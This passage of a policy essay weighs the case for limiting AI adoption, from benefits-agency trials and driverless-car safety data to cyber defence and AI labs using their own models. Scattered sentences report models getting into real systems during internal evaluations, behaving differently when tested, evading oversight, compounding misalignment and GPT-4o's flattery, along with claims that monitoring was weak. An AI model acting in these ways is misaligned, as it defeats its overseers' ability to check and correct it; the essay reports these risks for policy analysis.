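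Office work done with AI may be easier to move to another jurisdiction than self-driving cars. Uber had to load its cars onto trucks, while an insurer can send claims over the internet to a processing centre in another state. Legislators can respond by applying the rule where the affected person lives. The EU's AI Act does this by covering suppliers and users abroad when people use a system's output in the EU. Regulators can reach self-driving car companies in a similar way, since a company that wants to serve San Francisco must eventually drive there.

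### Rival states

Some opponents of limits worry less about accidents than about falling behind other countries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the best historical basis for this concern in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country gains power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the whole economy, more than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine-tool methods more widely across its industries and became the leading economic power. On this view, a country that limits AI adoption slows the process that matters most to its power relative to other countries.

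China has made AI adoption an official goal. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), issued in August 2025 for the country's "AI+" initiative, calls for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed a 70% penetration rate by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also calls for using AI in science, manufacturing, farming, education, health and government.

These targets are hard to compare with Western figures because the document does not define the penetration rate. The rate covers devices such as AI phones as well as agents, so China could meet the targets without letting AI make many important decisions. China wants fast adoption, but its policy contains some of the same caution as the limits its rivals are debating. The State Council asks officials to introduce AI into government affairs in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion" and calls for better ways to manage trial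 and error.

AI use is likely to leak very little between countries, in the formula's sense. If American benefits agencies handle fewer claims with AI, Chinese agencies do not handle more of them. China set its targets for its own reasons and would presumably pursue them whatever American agencies did. The slower country does lose relative strength, and how much it loses depends on which uses it slows.

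For most high-stakes civilian uses, the loss is probably small. As an invented example, suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to a country's growth, and a limit delays a tenth of that benefit by two years. Output would then be about 0.1% lower than without the limit. Ding's own history also weakens the case for haste. General-purpose technologies took decades to change the balance of power, so an extra six months of testing in a benefits office would make very little difference.

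The argument is much stronger for military use, where the Pentagon treats speed as decisive in its strategy, and for broad limits that slow ordinary work across the economy. A country that takes Ding seriously would therefore keep its limits narrow, spreading AI quickly through drafting, coding and logistics but holding back uses where an error could make someone lose their home or life.

### Rules that reach the less careful

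If leakage comes from differences between rules, the obvious remedy is a common rule. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and evaluate each report. Only 16 companies had submitted such reports voluntarily by late 2019. By January of that year, 62 developers had obtained California's compulsory permits.

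Voluntary rules have worked in some places. Pennsylvania published guidance for testing after the crash, and all six developers testing there applied for its optional permit, which they valued as a stamp of approval. But companies that want to avoid scrutiny are the least likely to volunteer. The NTSB counted 21 states with no rules on testing in June 2019, and Arizona had not tightened its rules when the agency's report came out that November.

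A common rule has to come from a body with authority over the most permissive place. A national legislature has that authority within its own country, but international agreements usually don't provide it. A national rule can also end leakage by lowering the standard, if it replaces stricter local rules with a weaker one.

Liability applies more widely than a limit, because a firm that harms someone can be sued whether or not the limit covers it. This gives the firms that a limit misses a reason to be careful. Liability has worked less well in practice. Uber could be sued in Arizona but still lacked an adequate safety culture, and the people whom MiDAS falsely accused of fraud waited years for a settlement. Liability also depends on victims knowing what happened, and a claimant whose caseworker secretly used a chatbot will probably never find out.

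Insurers could act sooner than courts, but they can only price risks they can see. An insurance requirement also works only as well as it is enforced. From March 2018, Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state that they met insurance and other requirements, but the state's transportation department had no process for checking these statements.

Contracts are more dependable when the government is the customer, because it can inspect the work and stop paying. But they don't restrict a lender that sells only to the public.

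The more immediate task for most organisations is to measure how much AI use their own limit shifts to personal tools. A benefits agency with 20 offices could choose ten at random to start with a strict cap and give the others a higher one. If the offices with the strict cap run 1,000 fewer claims a week through official AI tools than the others, and 150 more through personal ones, then m, the share of use displaced, is 15%. Network logs would miss caseworkers' phones, so the agency should also run an anonymous survey asking how many claims people ran through their own tools, and promise not to punish anyone who answers. No employer appears to have published such a comparison.

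## What is lost by waiting, and what happens when research continues

Limiting adoption has drawbacks even if it does not shift AI use to less careful adopters. People miss out wherever AI would have done better than the current process. Meanwhile, developers keep building stronger models, so organisations that hold back gain little experience with the systems they will eventually have to use.

### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

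The best-known estimate of what is lost by waiting is about driverless cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved and how safe ordinary driving became. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures in detail.

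| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year they are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Early release saved more lives than waiting over the long term in all 500 futures, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term.

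Releasing self-driving cars early would save very few of those lives in the first years. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of the miles would prevent about 37 of those deaths a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would prevent over 26,000. Early release saves more lives overall because buyers take decades to replace their old cars and self-driving cars improve slowly, from the miles they drive, so both processes need to start early.

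The assumption that AI needs wide use to improve quickly matters most for kinds of AI other than driverless cars. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could roughly match early release only if driverless cars improved quickly without wide use, which they considered implausible. Yet Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has come fairly close. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026) found that its cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. According to IIHS, the insurance institute that ran the study, Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles, or about 0.02% of the 222 billion miles people drove in those places.

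Kalra and Groves's result is therefore a strong argument against keeping good cars off the road for 20 years, but not against releasing them in steps, as Waymo did. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, so they doubled about every five months. At that pace, a fault that takes 14 days to find and repair would strike only about 1.07 times on average, by the earlier formula for growing use.

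Kalra thought the cars should be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect, rather than as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry. California's suspension of Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian suggests that her worry was reasonable. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

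### How good the crash evidence is

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek lists its main results, relative to the human benchmarks, as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

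Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had (95% fewer), or about 20 fewer per 100 million miles. If a cap on the fleet meant that people drove 100 million miles that Waymo would have driven, there would be about 20 more of these crashes, provided the comparison is fair and holds for those miles.

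The independent study gives a smaller reduction, partly because it counts milder crashes. The results also vary by city. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. At its average rate, Waymo would have less than one crash over that distance.

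Injury figures also make driverless taxis look safer because the taxis often travel without a passenger who could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between human-driven and driverless crashes. Empty cars do not affect counts of crashes, and Jang's other results agree with the studies of crash rates. In severe rear-end collisions, for example, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck the other vehicle.

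All these studies leave out freeways, and they provide little evidence yet about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. But the evidence is strong enough to conclude that a long delay for Waymo's present service, on the roads where it has been tested, would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. We can't conclude the same about driverless cars in general, because few other companies publish their mileage.

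### What a delay costs at the benefits agency

If staff can compare an AI system's error rate with that of the process it would replace, they can estimate what is lost by waiting. They multiply the difference between the two rates by the number of cases kept from the new system during the delay.

Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a day and its caseworkers get 2% of them wrong. The AI would get 1% wrong, though nobody knows this yet. If the agency waits six months (about 125 working days) without testing anything, claimants suffer about 1,250 more errors than they would have with the AI, and the agency still doesn't know the AI's error rate.

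A trial leads to far fewer additional errors. For 19 days the AI handles 200 claims a day and caseworkers handle the other 800, which results in 152 more errors than immediate full use would have. Suppose instead that the AI is really wrong on 3% of claims. Using it for every claim and discovering the problem after a year would lead to 2,500 additional errors, compared with 38 in the trial. If the trial correctly identifies which is more accurate, it is worth running when there is more than about a 6% chance that the AI is the worse of the two.

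Forgone benefits are therefore a good argument against delays in which nobody learns anything, and against keeping limits in place after a system has passed its tests. They are a poor argument for skipping the tests, because waiting loses those benefits only if the AI is better, which is what the tests are meant to find out. Before Michigan launched MiDAS, officials could have argued that each month of delay would lose savings, but almost all the fraud findings that the state later reviewed were wrong.

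Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. An AI that halves the overall error rate may still double it for people with irregular working hours, so a delay would protect those claimants but harm everyone else. An agency that tests each group separately can adopt the system only for the groups where it makes fewer errors.

### Defenders who adopt slowly

Cybersecurity differs from benefit claims because attackers are trying to make the defender fail, and they will not observe a limit on adoption. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software designed for testing defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

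When attackers work faster, defenders have less time to fix weaknesses. Suppose a benefits agency takes 30 days to find and fix a weakness in its systems, and attackers need 60 days to discover it. The agency has a safety margin of 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days, the agency's fix comes 20 days too late, even though the agency has changed nothing. If AI also lets the agency find and fix the weakness in 5 days, the fix comes 5 days before attackers would discover the weakness.

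Software makers are already fixing flaws faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. An agency that put every security update through a 19-day trial would leave its systems open to attackers who had read about the flaw on the first day. For security updates, a trial of a few hours on a small group of machines makes more sense.

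Automated hacking tools also caused alarm in the 2000s, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Serious defenders then adopted the same tools to test their own systems. The disruption was often worst before defenders had adapted, which is a reason for them not to be the last to adopt new tools.

Yet defenders cannot simply copy attackers. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's tool gets an immediate signal of whether it has broken in, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defensive tool gets no such clear signal and works on the live systems it protects, so a bad repair can shut down the organisation as thoroughly as an attack. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses and judging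 each by five criteria. The table applies these criteria to two possible uses at the benefits agency.

| Criterion | AI summarises threat reports for analysts | AI changes firewall rules by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One team | Every service behind the firewall |
| Impact of a mistake | Analysts overlook a warning | Claimants and staff lose access |
| Criticality | Low, since analysts still have the reports | High, since payments depend on the network |
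| Predictability | Easy to check against the original | Hard to foresee in old, connected systems |
| Reversibility | Analysts reread the report | Staff restore the old rules, if they notice in time |

The case for adopting defensive AI quickly is therefore strong for tools that find weaknesses or help people read, but weak for tools that act alone on live systems. Attackers' use of AI also doesn't justify fast adoption in the rest of the organisation, such as letting AI refuse benefit claims. Each new agent with access to the agency's records is another system that attackers could take over.

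The NCSC also said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attackers' current tools are easy to detect. A slow adopter with strong basic security may be safer than a fast one without it. An organisation that can afford only one improvement this year should probably replace forgotten passwords and unprotected connections rather than buy an AI agent.

### When research continues and use does not

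A limit on adoption leaves laboratories free to train stronger models, so the gap between what AI can do and what organisations have experience with can grow. Suppose a country freezes workplace use for a year while a developer finishes a better model every three months. With fewer customers, the developer has less reason to release each model, and outsiders learn little about them. Auditors, insurers and caseworkers keep learning the old model's faults. When the freeze ends, they receive four rounds of changes at once and can't easily tell which round caused any problem that appears. OpenAI had a smaller version of this problem with GPT-4o, when several changes that had each tested well combined to produce flattery.

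A stage gate can create a similar gap even without a freeze. If errors take 90 days to appear, the benefits agency's test of a new model takes about 109 days. If its supplier releases a new model every 60 days, each model the agency approves is on average almost two releases ahead of the last one it approved, and already out of date. The agency can narrow the gap by immediately giving each new release a small share of claims, while the version it has already tested handles the rest. Unlike a ban on new versions, a cap on volume can keep people's experience current.

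Limiting adoption could even speed up research, because customers and researchers use the same chips. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed devotes 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Suppose that quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed, as in one of Gan's examples, and that a limit on adoption cuts customers' use by a third. If the laboratory gives all the freed computing power to capability research, its share rises from 50% to 65% and it goes about 14% faster at first. If the laboratory loses so much revenue that it buys fewer chips, research slows down. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

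Some proposals for slowing research would instead push computing power towards customers. Gan describes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Capability research would keep 5%, a tenth of its share in the scenario, and by the same rule would run at about a third of its former speed. Adoption can be wide while research is slow, so a government that wanted to slow both would have to limit each separately.

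### Gradual release as a way to learn

OpenAI has long argued against developing AI in private and releasing it late. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that releasing successively stronger systems gives people and institutions time to understand them, adapt and write rules. The company also learns from its mistakes while the systems are weak enough to keep them bearable, which is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by doing. Early releases also give warnings that would otherwise arrive with a much stronger model.

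Release also spurs competitors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) lists a race between developers, with falling safety standards, among the risks of releasing the model. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters what would reduce that risk, and they predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicising it more quietly would both help. OpenAI spent eight months on safety work before the launch. It also noted that quiet publicity has limited effect when a model has striking new abilities that anyone can try.

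Developers learn mostly from varied use by people who report what goes wrong, while a release spurs rivals by showing what is possible and that customers will pay for it. A few hundred thousand careful users could reveal most of the common faults, but the same release would still show rivals what the model can do. Limiting use after an open release therefore preserves much of what OpenAI learns but does little to slow the race, except by reducing the money at stake.

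Gradual release also works only if the developer acts on what it learns. A release can be a small step in capability and still reach many users at once, as the GPT-4o update did. OpenAI's argument mostly supports small steps in capability, and a pace limit adds a separate precaution, small steps in use.

### AI companies as their own first adopters

Inside an AI company, limiting the use of AI is almost the same as limiting research. Anthropic (2025), an account of how the company's own staff work, describes them as some of the earliest adopters of AI. Their main product is the next model, so limiting their use of Claude would also slow the research.

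Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The figures come from a filing with American securities regulators, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A 45-fold increase in code does not mean an equal increase in progress, because much of the extra code may be tests, experiments and tools that nobody would have written by hand.

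Claude also makes more of the decisions. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

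A benefits agency that automates 26% of its decisions exposes claimants to errors in those decisions. If an AI laboratory automates the same share of its research, an error can pass into the next model and reach everyone who uses it. Anthropic has warned, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, could compound once AI systems build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The delay in detecting an error would then span several generations of models, and rolling back would mean discarding all of them.

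In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the evidence for Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and unpublished examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

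This reason for low risk is worrying because it weakens as models improve. A benefits agency whose system was safe only because it handled few claims would need stronger checks before handling more. Similarly, a laboratory should strengthen its checks before giving a more capable model wide access to its systems.

### Reviews before internal use

Laboratories have published a few stage gates of their own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before staff began to use an early version widely. It was the first such review the company had arranged. The September 2025 update to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research.

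A laboratory can run many tests at once during a 24-hour review. If it ran 10,000 simulated tasks without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate in similar tasks below 1 in 3,300. But thousands of agents might complete more than 3,300 real tasks within days, enough to expect a failure at that rate. The limit is also unreliable if the model behaves differently when tested, and a 24-hour review cannot reveal faults that build up over weeks. The laboratory could learn more by expanding internal use in steps and checking a set number of tasks at each one.

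The AI Futures Project has proposed a longer wait, which Gan includes among the rules in the model. Laboratories would do capability research only with older models, nine months old in the group's example, while customers could keep using the latest one. In Gan's scenario, research with AI that beats top human experts goes ten times as fast as research with AI that only automates software engineering, given the same computing power, so a laboratory restricted to an older model would lose part of that gain. The rule is a pace limit on a single adopter. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know which model the researchers were using, and only the company has complete records of that.

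No company has much reason to accept such a limit alone. In his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also reads the filing as meaning that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and regulates the most advanced AI models, covers developers' internal use of those models. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on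 another reasonable schedule they set. The law doesn't require state approval, a waiting period or a cap on use.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including its development. They must also report how they have used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. But that report is due when the model goes on the market, so a company could use a model in its own research for months before reporting it.

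Both sets of rules make internal use of AI more visible but don't control how fast it grows. A regulator could also ask how many tasks AI does inside the company and what share of them people check. If SB 53's quarterly summaries included these figures, they would show how quickly exposure is growing.

### Dangers outside the reach of a limit on adoption

Some risks, such as the theft of a model's weights, do not depend on how many organisations use the model. Weights are the numbers that a developer sets in training and that determine how the model behaves. A thief with enough computing power can run the stolen model without the developer's monitoring, and can remove safeguards by training it further. An unreleased model is as exposed to theft as one with a billion users, and perhaps more attractive to steal. The remedy is security at the laboratory. SB 53 requires large developers to describe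 how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU code requires signatories to protect theirs.

Open models, whose weights anyone may download, present a similar problem without a theft. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies or roll back their use. Stopping all of a country's banks and hospitals from adopting AI would not remove any copies from the criminals behind the attacks that the NCSC described. Any limit on this kind of misuse has to come before publication, for example through tests for dangerous abilities or the removal of hazardous material from the training data. After publication, people can only strengthen the attackers' targets.

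A third danger arises before a model has any customers. OpenAI and Anthropic models got into real systems during internal evaluations. Martin reports in his September article that models from Google and Meta did the same in the summer of 2026.

Gan's model includes two kinds of danger that help to explain the gap. The first builds up each month that an AI model of a given ability exists and is in use. The second comes with each advance to a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows. A limit on adoption may reduce some of the first, because fewer systems depend on the AI model and fewer agents have access to those systems. It doesn't change the second, which depends on how far the laboratory advances, regardless of how many customers are waiting.
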